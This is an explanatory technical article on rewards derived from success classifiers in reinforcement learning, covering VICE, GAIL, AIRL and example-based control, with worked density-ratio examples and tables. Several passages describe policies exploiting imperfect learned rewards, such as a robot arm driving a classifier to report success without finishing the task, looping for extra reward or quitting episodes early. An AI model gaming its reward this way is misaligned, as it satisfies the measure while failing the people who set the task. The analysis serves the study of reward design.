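# Discriminator-derived rewards outside the support of the success examples

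## How a classifier of success becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. The policy acts, a *reward* function scores each step, and an optimiser changes the policy to raise the total score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. With a discriminator-derived reward, the designer instead collects examples of the task done well, trains a classifier to tell them from the policy's own behaviour, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. The idea comes from work on image generation and imitation learning in the mid-2010s, and researchers in 2026 still train robot policies and language models with versions of it.

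### A task given only by pictures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes a simulated task in which a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom pushes a cylinder to a goal position. The policy receives joint angles, joint velocities and a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, and it outputs joint torques. If the program had access to the cylinder's coordinates, the reward could be written in one line of code: minus the distance from cylinder to goal, minus a fifth of the distance from cylinder to arm. The experimenters used this reward for comparison. But a real camera doesn't provide coordinates. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, notes that earlier work on real robots got around this with thermal cameras or purpose-built vision systems, and that each new task needs its own setup.

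Pictures of the finished result are easier to collect. Someone puts the block on the mark, photographs it, moves the arm, and photographs it again. These pictures are the *success examples*, and they are the only description of the task used in training. The simulated pusher still used 10,000 success states, but a later variant that Singh describes used about 80 images plus 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers from a person.

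The *state* s is the situation at one moment, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that state. If we run the policy for many episodes and record every state it visits, the frequencies of those states give its *state distribution*, which changes when the policy changes. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses the name "occupancy measure" for the version over state–action pairs, with later steps counting for less. The *density* of a distribution at a point x is how concentrated its probability is around x, and its *support* is the region where it has any probability. We write p+(x) for the density of the success examples and π(x) for the density of the policy's own samples, where x may be a picture, a state–action pair or, later on, a text. The argument in the brackets distinguishes π(x) from π(a|s).

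In the block example, p+ covers only pictures with the block on the mark. An untrained policy moves aimlessly near its starting pose and barely shifts the block. The policy's distribution therefore hardly overlaps with p+ at first, but the mathematics behind the reward is cleanest where the two overlap.

### From log-odds to a density ratio

The classifier, or *discriminator*, is a function D(x) between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that x came from the success examples and not from the *negative pool*, the collection of inputs that serve as the other class. In the basic scheme the negative pool is just the current policy samples. The odds are D/(1 − D), and the *log-odds* are

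log D(x) − log(1 − D(x)).

The *logit reward* is the log-odds of the classifier's probability of success D, log(D / (1 − D)). It is 0 at D = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9, about 6.9 at 0.999, and about −6.9 at 0.001, and it is unbounded in both directions. The last operation in a typical neural classifier converts an unbounded number into a probability. Taking the log-odds reverses this operation, so the reward is the network's raw output.

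Training adjusts D to make log D large on success examples and log(1 − D) large on policy samples. With unlimited data and classes of equal size, the quantity to maximise is

∫ [ p+(x) log D(x) + π(x) log(1 − D(x)) ] dx.

Suppose D is flexible enough to take any value at any point. Then each x is a separate little problem. Fix one, and write a for p+(x), b for π(x) and y for D(x). The expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has derivative a/y − b/(1 − y), which vanishes when a(1 − y) = by, that is, at y = a/(a + b). The expression is concave in y, so this is the maximum:

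D*(x) = p+(x) / (p+(x) + π(x)).

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this for a generator of images, whose output distribution stood where π stands here. The rest is one line of algebra. Since 1 − D* equals π/(p+ + π), the shared denominator cancels in the odds and

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log( p+(x) / π(x) ).

So the ideal logit reward is the log of a *density ratio*. An image twenty times as dense among the success examples as among the policy samples gets a reward of log 20, about 3.0. An image twenty times rarer gets −3.0, and one equally common in both gets 0. The classifier estimates this ratio directly, which is useful because estimating either density would be close to hopeless for images.

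The quotient is a comparison, though it is easy to misread as a measure of whether the block is on the mark. As the policy improves, π(x) rises on the successful pictures, so the same picture gets a lower reward than before. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trains a seven-billion-parameter robot policy with this reward and says it measures "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". Its discriminator receives eight joint positions of the arm and nothing about the object the arm is supposed to move.

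Classes are rarely of equal size, but this turns out to be a small matter. If a fraction w of the training set consists of success examples and the rest of policy samples, the same derivation gives D* = w·p+ / (w·p+ + (1 − w)·π), and the logit becomes

log( p+(x) / π(x) ) + log( w / (1 − w) ).

The second term doesn't depend on x. With 1,000 success pictures and 10,000 policy samples, it is log 0.1, about −2.3, wherever both densities are positive. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows that multiplying the odds by the inverse ratio of the class proportions recovers the density ratio. In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) conclude that changing the class proportions doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. When every episode has the same length, a constant per step adds the same amount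 to every episode's total reward, so it has no effect on the policy. But when the robot can end an episode early, each extra step lowers the total by about 2.3, and a policy can raise its total by quitting.

### The VICE loop

Fu and colleagues call their method VICE, after the title of the paper. The user supplies success examples, the program initialises a policy and a discriminator, and then a loop runs:

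1. Run the current policy and store the states and actions it produces.
2. Fit the discriminator by logistic regression, with label 1 for success examples and label 0 for the new policy samples.
3. Use the log-odds as the reward and update the policy to earn more of it.
4. Return to the first step with the changed policy.

For the pusher, the loop ran 1,000 times with a batch size of 10,000. Suppose the optimiser finds an arm pose that blocks the camera's view of the mark, and D happens to be 0.99 there. The policy drifts towards that pose, and on the next pass pictures of it enter the negative pool with label 0. The success examples contain nothing like them, so D falls for that pose and the reward falls too.

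The exact logit, averaged over the policy's own samples, equals the negative of the *KL divergence* from π to p+ (the average of log(π/p+) under π, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). This average is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy's samples have the same distribution as the success examples, which is where the loop is heading. At that point D is 1/2 everywhere. Oddly, the robot's genuine successes also go into the negative pool under label 0, and by the end a finished task gets the same zero reward as anything else the policy still does.

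VICE also lets the user choose whether an event, such as "the block is on the mark", should happen at every step or at least once. The paper models the event as having some probability at each step and derives a separate policy update for each choice. For a pushing task, "at least once" is usually closer to what people mean.

Training the classifier only once takes less compute. Fu and colleagues set up this baseline with equal numbers of success states and states from a random policy, then held the network fixed while the policy trained against it. We call this discriminator *frozen*, to distinguish it from VICE's *retrained* one. With unlimited data, the frozen discriminator's logit is log(p+/π₀), where π₀ is the density of the random policy's states. This ratio is valid, but after a few policy updates it compares the success images with behaviour that the robot no longer shows. Worse,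 a learning policy moves the arm into configurations that neither the success examples nor the random policy covered, where training did not constrain the classifier.

Singh shows a case in which a real robot arm is supposed to get a green object onto a red marker. The arm moves in a peculiar way and the classifier outputs a success probability of 1.0, although the object is not on the marker. To prevent this with a fixed classifier, the user would have to supply negative examples from every part of the space the robot might reach. The fixed classifier also failed on the simulated pusher, where VICE succeeded. Its advantage over a retrained classifier is that the reward does not change during training, so the optimiser has a fixed target and an engineer can inspect the reward before anything trains on it.

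### VICE's structured discriminator

So far D has been a free classifier, a network that takes x and returns a probability. VICE uses a more constrained form that it takes from an earlier method, AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced:

D(s,a) = p(s,a) / (p(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Only p is a learned function here. The program has the policy, so it can compute π(a|s) exactly. The log-odds are log p(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's actions, the second term is the policy's entropy, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms already add as a bonus to keep the policy's choices varied. Once training has converged, log p still contains the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, whereas the logit of a free discriminator is constant at zero and useless as a reward for anything else. This is Fu, Luo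 and Levine's main complaint about free discriminators.

How much the structure helps with the block is less clear. The negatives that reach the classifier have density d(s)·π(a|s), where d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and the formula contains only the second factor. Set the structured odds, p(s,a)/π(a|s), equal to the true ratio, p+(s,a)/(d(s)·π(a|s)), and the learned part has to come out as

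p(s,a) = p+(s,a) / d(s).

The part the network must estimate still includes the state density, which shifts whenever the policy does. An appendix to the VICE paper describes the link between the discriminator and the underlying theory as approximate, because the derivation uses a fixed uniform distribution in place of the policy's changing state distribution and adds a learnable constant for the missing factors. A constant can't represent a density that varies from state to state. In a task where pictures define success, nearly all the information is in the state, so supplying the action probability, as the structured form does, doesn't remove the main difficulty.

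### Relatives of the method

VICE needs examples of end states, while the older adversarial methods need full *demonstrations*. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines these as records of the states an expert visited and the actions the expert took. GAIL (Ho and Ermon) trains an unstructured discriminator to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the policy's, and uses it to make the policy's occupancy measure match the expert's. (Its labels are reversed, with D near 1 for the policy, so the policy minimises log D.) AIRL trains the structured discriminator on the same kind of data to recover a reward function that still works when the environment's dynamics change.

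*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) calls the setting with end states only *example-based control*. The paper points out that, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a state solves the task is proportional to p+(s)/u(s), where p+(s) is the density of the success examples and u(s) is how often the person who gathered them visited that state, successfully or not. Nobody records u, so a classifier uses the density of the negative pool instead. This is right only if the robot and the person tend to visit the same states, and more data does not fix the error when they don't. In the paper's example, a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. The robot would come to treat the high shelf as the better solution, though it is also the harder one to reach.

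Robotics groups in 2026 tend to bound the log-odds before using them as a reward. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to distinguish steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones, clip its log-odds to a fixed range, and add them to a 0-or-1 reward for finishing. *PAKT* (2026) discards the magnitude and gives a reward of 1 if the success classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

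With language models, x is a response to a prompt and the success examples are texts from a stronger "teacher" model. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a discriminator to tell teacher responses from student responses and retrain it as the student improves. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also keeps older student responses among the negatives, on the grounds that the reward depends explicitly on which student distribution supplies them.

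### The number where there are no examples

All of these rewards depend on a ratio with p+(x) as its numerator, and in the block example p+ is zero almost everywhere. A 64-by-64 colour image is a list of 12,288 numbers, and very few such lists depict a block on a mark. A finite sample covers even less of the space. Ho and Ermon observe that in a large environment most of the expert's estimated occupancy values will be exactly zero for lack of data. The *off-support region* is the set of inputs where the success examples have no density, or almost none. Early in training, a policy spends most of its time in this region.

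The derivation is little help in determining what reward the policy receives where there are no success examples, or whether that reward means anything. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator "does not need to be defined" outside the two supports. In the version of their method that counts visits, Tsao and colleagues have to stipulate that log 0 and log 0/0 both mean minus infinity, which clipping then turns into an ordinary penalty. A neural network has no such rule built in. It returns a finite number for any image, and the optimiser treats that number the same way whether or not it is based on data.

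## What the exact ratio says where a density is zero

If the classifier has unlimited data, can take any value at any input, and training has found the best value everywhere, the logit reward equals log(p+/π) exactly. Any remaining fault then comes from the ratio itself rather than the network.

### Four kinds of state

The block task can be reduced to four states. In the success examples, the block is on the mark, usually with the arm withdrawn and sometimes with the gripper still touching the block. The policy mostly leaves the block where it started, but one time in ten it gets the block onto the mark and withdraws the arm. The block has never landed on the floor in the examples or in training.

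| State | p+ | π | What the classifier maximises | Best D | Logit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mark, arm withdrawn | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 log D + 0.1 log(1 − D) | 0.857 | log 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| On the mark, gripper touching | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 log D | 1 | +∞ |
| At the starting place | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 log(1 − D) | 0 | −∞ |
| On the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | any value | undefined |

With the arm withdrawn, the two terms pull D in opposite directions and the maximum lies between 0 and 1. With the gripper touching, only log D remains, so the maximum is at D = 1. At the starting place, only log(1 − D) remains, so the maximum is at D = 0. On the floor, the expression is zero whatever D is, so changing D there from 0.001 to 0.999 moves the reward from −6.9 to 6.9 without changing the loss. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues leaves out only this case. More data of the same kinds would not change the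 result, because neither source ever produces the floor state.

The gripper state gets a reward of +∞ only because the policy has never reached it. Both on-the-mark states are successes, and the examples show the withdrawn arm more often. If the policy begins to reach the gripper state one step in a thousand, a retrained discriminator gives a ratio of 400 and a logit of 6.0 there. A frozen discriminator keeps giving +∞ however often the policy returns.

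Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the density ratio is formally a *Radon–Nikodym derivative*. This derivative exists only if π gives positive probability to every set that has positive probability under p+, and the gripper state breaks that condition. Even where the derivative exists, its values on sets that π never visits are arbitrary. Those values don't affect any average under π, but they matter in reinforcement learning because the next policy update may move probability onto those states.

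The −∞ also prevents the exact objective from ranking any two policies that both still visit states outside the success support. For the policy in the table, the average logit over its own samples is 0.1 × 1.79 plus 0.9 × (−∞), which is −∞. A better policy that leaves the block at the start only one time in a hundred also averages −∞.

The situation in the toy table may also be the normal one for images. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove that if the supports of two distributions lie in separate closed and bounded regions, with a gap between them, then there is a smooth discriminator with perfect accuracy and zero slope everywhere on both supports. They construct it by widening each region by a third of the gap, setting D to 1 on one and 0 on the other, and joining the two smoothly in the space between. Any smooth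 join works, so the theory doesn't constrain the discriminator there.

They then extend the result to supports that are low-dimensional surfaces, which may cross as long as they don't run along each other. Under mild conditions, both KL divergences are then infinite, however close the surfaces are. They also stopped an image generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and trained a fresh discriminator against each version. Each discriminator's error dropped quickly towards zero, and accuracy sometimes reached 1 within 50 iterations, even though the images after 25 passes looked remarkably good.

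How far this applies to a robot is uncertain. The camera's pictures depend on a few joint angles and the block's position, so they lie on a thin surface in the space of 12,288 numbers. If the person and the robot use the same camera and table, the two surfaces coincide wherever the robot succeeds, and the theorem doesn't apply. A change of lighting between the two sessions could be enough to separate them. Arjovsky and Bottou worry about the slope of D because an image generator learns through it. A reinforcement-learning policy receives only the value of D, but a value that is the same for every policy sample is no more informative than a zero slope.

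Adding success examples to the negative pool removes the +∞, because the denominator is then positive wherever the expert density is. *OLLIE* (Yue, Hua and colleagues, 2024) does this by combining expert and supplementary data in the pool. The log-ratio is still −∞ where only the expert density is zero, and undefined where both densities are zero.

### Two bell curves

The trouble starts well before either density reaches zero. Let x be a single number, and let the policy's samples follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The success examples follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Both densities are positive everywhere, so every logit is finite:

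log( p+(x) / π(x) ) = (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/(2σ²) − log σ.

| x | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −20 | −200.8 | 24.7 |
| −1 (policy mean) | −2 | −7.3 | −1.2 |
| 1 (success mean) | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 20 | −100.8 | 49.7 |

When σ = 1, the x² terms cancel and the logit is 2x. A typical success example gets a reward of 2, while a point at x = 10, nine standard deviations beyond the middle of the examples, gets 20. The success density there is about 10⁻¹⁸, but the policy density is even smaller, about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. The reward has no maximum, so if the discriminator is frozen, a policy that has reached the success examples can increase its reward by moving past them.

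When the success examples are more tightly clustered, the logit has a maximum, but in the wrong place. With σ = 0.5, the logit is −1.5x² + 5x − 0.81, which peaks at x = 5/3 (about 1.67). The reward is therefore highest 1.33 standard deviations past the success mean, on the side away from the policy. Between the mean and the peak, the success density falls by a factor of 2.4 while the policy density falls by a factor of 4.7, so the ratio nearly doubles.

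The result is strangest when the success examples are more widely spread. With σ = 2, the logit is 0.375x² + 1.25x − 0.32, which has a minimum at about −1.67 and rises without limit in both directions. The reward is positive everywhere to the left of −3.57, even though success lies to the right of the policy. About one policy sample in 200 already falls in that region. At x = −10 the reward is 24.7, far more than any ordinary success example receives.

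The coefficient of x² is half of 1/s² − 1/σ², where s is the policy's standard deviation. This term dominates far from both distributions, so the sign of the reward there depends only on which distribution is wider. Training often makes a policy less random. If its samples become less spread out than the success examples, we should expect the two-sided pattern.

These values are all correct. A sample at x = −10 is about 52 billion times more likely to be a success example than a policy sample, but only about one success example in 50 million falls that far to the left. A high ratio can mean that success examples are common at x, or only that policy samples are even rarer there. Because the classifier only compares the two sources, its output doesn't show whether a sample is unlikely under both.

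Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) call this effect a "misleading reward" in *Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning*. Their reward contains the ratio of the expert's state density to the policy's. In their illustration, two states are equally common in the demonstrations, but the estimated policy density is 0.1 at one and 0.05 at the other, so the ratios are 10 and 20. They attribute the effect to estimation error in the policy's density and fix it by mixing the expert density into the denominator, which caps the ratio at 2. Estimation error seems to be only part of the cause, since the exact ratio behaves the same way for the bell curves.

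Another response is to estimate separately whether an input lies within the expert's support. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) fits a score for this to the demonstrations alone and multiplies the discriminator's reward by it. The paper interprets the score as confidence in the reward. In the bell-curve example, a good score would be close to zero at both −10 and 10. The paper uses a reward that is never negative, which the method requires because multiplying a large negative logit by a score near zero would cancel the penalty for leaving the support.

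### From the ratio to a reward, and when the episode ends

The logit is one of several ways to turn D into a reward. Chirra and colleagues write the usual choices as functions of the log-ratio ℓ, and in theory each corresponds to a different measure of distance between the two distributions. Here softplus(ℓ) means log(1 + e^ℓ).

| Reward | As a function of ℓ | D → 0 | D = ½ | D → 1 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
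| log D | −softplus(−ℓ) | −∞ | −0.69 | 0 | never positive |
| −log(1 − D) | softplus(ℓ) | 0 | 0.69 | +∞ | never negative |
| Logit | ℓ | −∞ | 0 | +∞ | both |
| FAIRL | −ℓ·e^ℓ | 0 | 0 | −∞ | positive below ½, negative above |

The logit is the sum of log D and −log(1 − D), so it is −∞ when D is 0 and +∞ when D is 1. FAIRL, an imitation method built on the KL divergence from p+ to π, reverses the usual order. In the gripper state, a success that the policy has never reached, the logit is +∞, log D is 0 and the FAIRL reward is −∞. All three are functions of the same density ratio, so the sign of the reward in that state depends on which function the designer chooses. Chirra and colleagues also used automated search to find a reward with values between 0 and 1, which removes both infinities. No function of the ratio can help with the floor state, because the ratio is undefined there.

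When episodes can end, the sign of the reward also affects whether the policy benefits from ending them. A standard program gives no reward after the last step, so the return from then on is exactly zero. The policy therefore gains by prolonging the episode if the reward at every step is positive, and by ending it if the reward at every step is negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the first effect in a world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The expert's moves are half 1→2 and half 2→goal. The looping policy's are half 1→2, a quarter 2→1 and a quarter 2→goal. The optimal discriminator output D is therefore 1/2 for 1→2, 2/3 for 2→goal and 0 for 2→1, and the corresponding rewards under −log(1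 − D) are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert and 2.44 for the looping policy, so the reward favours looping even when the discriminator is optimal.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out how general this is. They consider an oracle that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other, and a policy that follows the expert up to the final step, then alternates for ever between a wrong action and a right one. With a discount factor γ, the finishing step is worth R, and alternating from the same point is worth γR/(1 − γ²). Alternating is worth at least as much as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ is at least about 0.618. At the common value of 0.99, it is worth about fifty times as much.

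An all-negative reward such as log D has the opposite bias, toward ending the episode early. With exact values, an action that the expert never takes has a reward of −∞, which should deter quitting that way, but real implementations limit the penalty. Suppose the designer clips D at 0.01, so that the penalty for a single step is at most 4.6. A clumsy policy with D = 0.1 along its whole path gets a penalty of 2.3 per step, or 46 over another twenty steps. If knocking the block off the table ends the episode, the policy gets a single penalty of 4.6 instead. The same bias helps when the only way to end an episode is to finish the task, and Kostrikov and colleagues note that log D can then do well without any expert data.

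Jena and colleagues repeat their argument for a reward that can be positive or negative. Their oracle gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other, so neither looping nor exiting early can beat the expert. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) similarly describes the logit as a centrally symmetric reward that overcomes both biases under such an oracle. Real logits aren't symmetric in this way while the policy is still learning. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that early in training the discriminator separates the two sources easily, so most steps get negative rewards and the policy learns to end the episode early. This is consistent with the exact theory, in which the average logit over the policy's own samples stays below zero until the policy matches the examples.

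Kostrikov and colleagues learn a separate reward for the state after an episode ends. They add a marker to every state showing whether the episode is over, so the discriminator can estimate whether being finished is typical of the expert. This replaces the arbitrary zero with an ordinary density ratio. Jena and colleagues object that one marker covers every kind of ending. In a grid world where reaching the goal and entering lava both end the episode, the state afterwards is the same, so the policy receives the same reward there in either case.

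### Whether the ratio measures success

So far the question has been what the ratio does. The shelf example from Eysenbach and colleagues points to a more basic objection, that the ratio isn't the quantity the designer wants. The probability that a state solves the task also depends on u(s), how often the person who gave the examples visited that state:

P(success | s) = p+(s) · P(success) / u(s),

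The examples reveal p+ but contain no trace of u.

Suppose the person can push the block from the left or the right, and provides 100 pictures of success. Those pictures could have been produced in two quite different ways.

| Direction | Success pictures | Attempts, history A | Success rate, A | Attempts, history B | Success rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 80 | 160 | 50% | 80 | 100% |
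| From the right | 20 | 20 | 100% | 200 | 10% |

The pictures are the same in both histories, so no method that uses only the pictures can determine which direction works better. If the robot currently uses each direction half the time, the logit is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the left and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the right. That ranking is correct in history B, but in history A it gives the robot more reward for going left, which fails half the time.

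Substituting Bayes' rule into the logit shows where the unwanted part comes from:

log( p+(s)/π(s) ) = log P(success | s) + log( u(s)/π(s) ) − log P(success).

The last term is the same for every state. The middle term does not depend on whether s solves the task. It is large wherever the person went more often than the robot does, and it is zero only if the two visit states equally often.

The mismatch is worst off the support. Suppose the robot finds a way to leave the block on the mark with the arm in a pose that the person never used. Then u(s) and p+(s) are both zero. The formula for P(success | s) gives 0/0, which is undefined, as it should be without data on that state, but the logit is −∞, the same as for a block that never moved.

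Eysenbach and colleagues propose to plan for the least favourable u. An imaginary opponent picks u after seeing the policy, and the policy has to do as well as possible against that choice:

max over π, min over u, of Σ π(s) · p+(s) · P(success) / u(s).

The inner problem has a closed solution. The opponent must spread a total probability of 1 over the states, and a Lagrange multiplier gives the best spread as u(s) proportional to √(π(s)·p+(s)). Putting this back in, the policy's guaranteed value is

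( Σ √(π(s)·p+(s)) )² · P(success).

The sum inside the brackets measures overlap and equals 1 − H²/2, where H² = Σ (√π(s) − √p+(s))² is the *squared Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no common support. Maximising the guaranteed value therefore means minimising H². In the pushing example, a robot that only pushes from the left is guaranteed 0.8 × P(success), one that uses both directions equally is guaranteed 0.9 × P(success), and one that copies the 80–20 split is guaranteed the full P(success). The opponent makes any behaviour the policy overuses look less successful, so the safest policy reproduces the examples in their original proportions.

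The published lemma is slightly stronger than its proof supports. It equates the worst-case value with 1 − H²/2, whereas the appendix derives the square of that expression times P(success). The best policy is the same under both. More awkwardly, the derivation never requires the hypothetical success probabilities to stay below 1. For the robot that uses both directions equally, the opponent's choice implies a success probability of 1.2 × P(success) for going left, which is impossible if P(success) is above 0.83.

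Hellinger distance handles zero densities much better than the average logit, because states where only one density is positive add nothing to the overlap. In the four-state table, the overlap squared is 0.06 for the policy that succeeds one time in ten, and 0.54 for a policy that withdraws the arm after a success nine times in ten and otherwise fails. The average logit was −∞ for every such policy. However, if the supports don't meet at all, every policy has an overlap of zero. A genuine success in a new pose also still earns nothing.

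The paper's algorithm doesn't solve this worst-case problem directly. It trains a classifier of future success. Eysenbach and colleagues show that if the method keeps refitting on fresh policy data, there is no reason to change a policy that exactly matches p+. They call this result quite weak. To match p+, the robot would have to spend every time step in a success state, and the proof doesn't show that training ever reaches such a policy.

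Fu and colleagues interpret the reward in VICE differently, defining it as log p(e = 1 | s, a), the log-probability that an event happens. They replace the unknown visitation u with a fixed uniform state distribution. Since u is then constant, the success density is proportional to the event probability by Bayes' rule. They also use the uniform distribution for the negatives, so it cancels from the ratio. Using the same distribution in both places is a special case of the equal visitation that Eysenbach and colleagues say such methods need. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's actual samples are biased negatives.

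They also state a different aim, which is imitation, or learning a model whose samples match the data. The reward log(p+/π) is right for that aim because its average is minus the KL divergence they want to reduce. The disagreement is partly about what success examples are for. If the 80–20 split between left and right is part of the task, VICE's objective is correct and the success rates are irrelevant. But someone who photographs a block on a mark usually cares only that the block gets there.

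The bell curves show how much depends on the uniform assumption. If it held, the event probability would be proportional to p+(x) and would peak at x = 1 for every σ, as a designer would hope. With negatives from the actual policy and σ = 1, the logit is 2x. This grows without bound as x increases, so subtracting a constant cannot turn it into a log-probability, which can never exceed zero.

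## What a finite sample can and cannot tell the classifier

The analysis so far assumes that the classifier has unlimited data. A real one gets perhaps 200 pictures of success and a few thousand policy samples. With finite data, some of the infinities in the exact theory become wide ranges, and others become finite numbers that depend on how long the classifier is trained.

### What an empty region shows

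Suppose none of 200 success examples falls in some region A, say pictures with the block on the mark and the arm parked behind it. If a share q of all successes lay in A, 200 independent examples would all miss it with probability (1 − q)²⁰⁰. This probability drops to 5% at q = 0.0149, so at 95% confidence the sample rules out only shares above about 1.5%.

Suppose also that the policy enters A in 0.1% of its steps. The density ratio, averaged over A, may then be anything from 0 to 0.015/0.001 = 15, and the logit anything from −∞ to 2.7. The 200 pictures are therefore consistent with A either containing no success states or being fifteen times as common among success states as among the states the policy visits.

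More examples narrow this range slowly. With n examples, the upper limit on the share is roughly 3/n, so lowering the upper limit on the ratio to 1 takes 3,000 examples, and lowering it to 0.1 takes 30,000. The range also narrows when the policy visits A more often. If the policy spends 10% of its steps in A, the original 200 examples limit the ratio to at most 0.15 and the logit to at most −1.9. A fixed set of examples is therefore much more informative about regions where the policy spends its time than about a region it has only just found.

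The classifier's output doesn't show how wide the range is. A batch of 10,000 policy samples contains about ten from A, and the success examples contain none. On those data alone, the logistic loss is lowest at D = 0, the bottom of the range. But a network usually can't set D for A separately, so it returns a finite number that depends on neighbouring inputs.

Even the 1.5% figure is optimistic. Pictures from one session resemble each other, so 200 of them may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. The calculation also requires choosing A before looking at the examples. Otherwise, A could be the set of all possible pictures except those 200, which contains none of the success examples but will contain nearly every future success.

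### Separable samples and the size of the logit

Two samples are *separable* if some classifier of the chosen type gets every label right. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for linear classifiers: no input is a weighted sum of the others. The pusher's pictures have 12,288 numbers each. If they met this condition, a linear classifier on raw pixels could separate 200 success examples from 10,000 policy samples, even if the labels were assigned at random. A deep network is much more flexible than a linear classifier.

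On separable data, no finite logits minimize the logistic loss. A success example with logit z adds log(1 + e^(−z)) to the loss, which falls as z rises, and a policy sample adds log(1 + e^z), which falls as z drops. Once every logit has the right sign, doubling them all lowers every term.

The smallest case has one success example at x = 1, one policy sample at x = −1 and a logit of w·x. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 with a step size of 1.

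| Training | Logit of the success example |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 14.5 |
| To convergence, with a penalty of 0.01·w²/2 | 3.9 |
| To convergence, with a penalty of 0.0001·w²/2 | 7.8 |

All four rows use the same two data points. Each tenfold increase in training time adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the reward, but this growth carries no information about the density ratio.

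*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this pattern is general for linear classifiers. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights equal ŵ·log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector ŵ points in the *maximum-margin* direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes, and is scaled so that the closest examples have a logit of 1 under ŵ. Under the trained weights, those examples therefore have logits of about log t, and examples further from the boundary have larger ones. The training loss falls like 1/t, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit only like 1/log t. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes late training as lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

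If the final direction puts a new input on the wrong side of the boundary, the loss on that input also grows like log t. Soudry and colleagues show this in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Passes through the data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
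| Error on held-out images | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Loss on held-out images | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The network classified held-out images more accurately even as its loss on them more than doubled. If the misclassified images account for nearly all of that loss, their average loss rose from about 4 to about 13, so the network made fewer mistakes but with far more confidence. Soudry and colleagues advise watching the error rate and disregarding the rising loss, which is sensible when only the label matters. But a logit reward uses the size of the output, so for a reward the rising loss is a better warning sign than the error rate.

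The theorem covers plain gradient descent. In a small test, the Adam optimiser settled on a different direction. VICE also changes the policy samples on every pass, so its discriminator never trains for a million steps on one data set. Its logits will therefore depend on the number of discriminator steps per policy update, which most people choose for speed.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the growth would be harmless if the logit were the only term in the objective. But the objective usually includes other terms, such as an entropy bonus or a separate task reward, and the logit's size determines how much it counts relative to them.

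### What carries over from perfect discriminators

Finite samples also make the perfect discriminators of the previous section much easier to obtain. Arjovsky and Bottou's theorems depended on the shape of the two supports, but two finite sets of photographs are isolated points, and the sets almost never have a point in common. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) argues that a discriminator constant on each class is an "inevitable consequence" of training on samples instead of the full distributions.

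Arjovsky and Bottou's results about the consequences of perfect discrimination mostly concern the slope of D, which an image generator learns from. They prove that if D is within ε of a perfect discriminator, in both value and slope, the training signal to the generator is smaller than M·ε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's parameters affect its images. In their experiment, the signal shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

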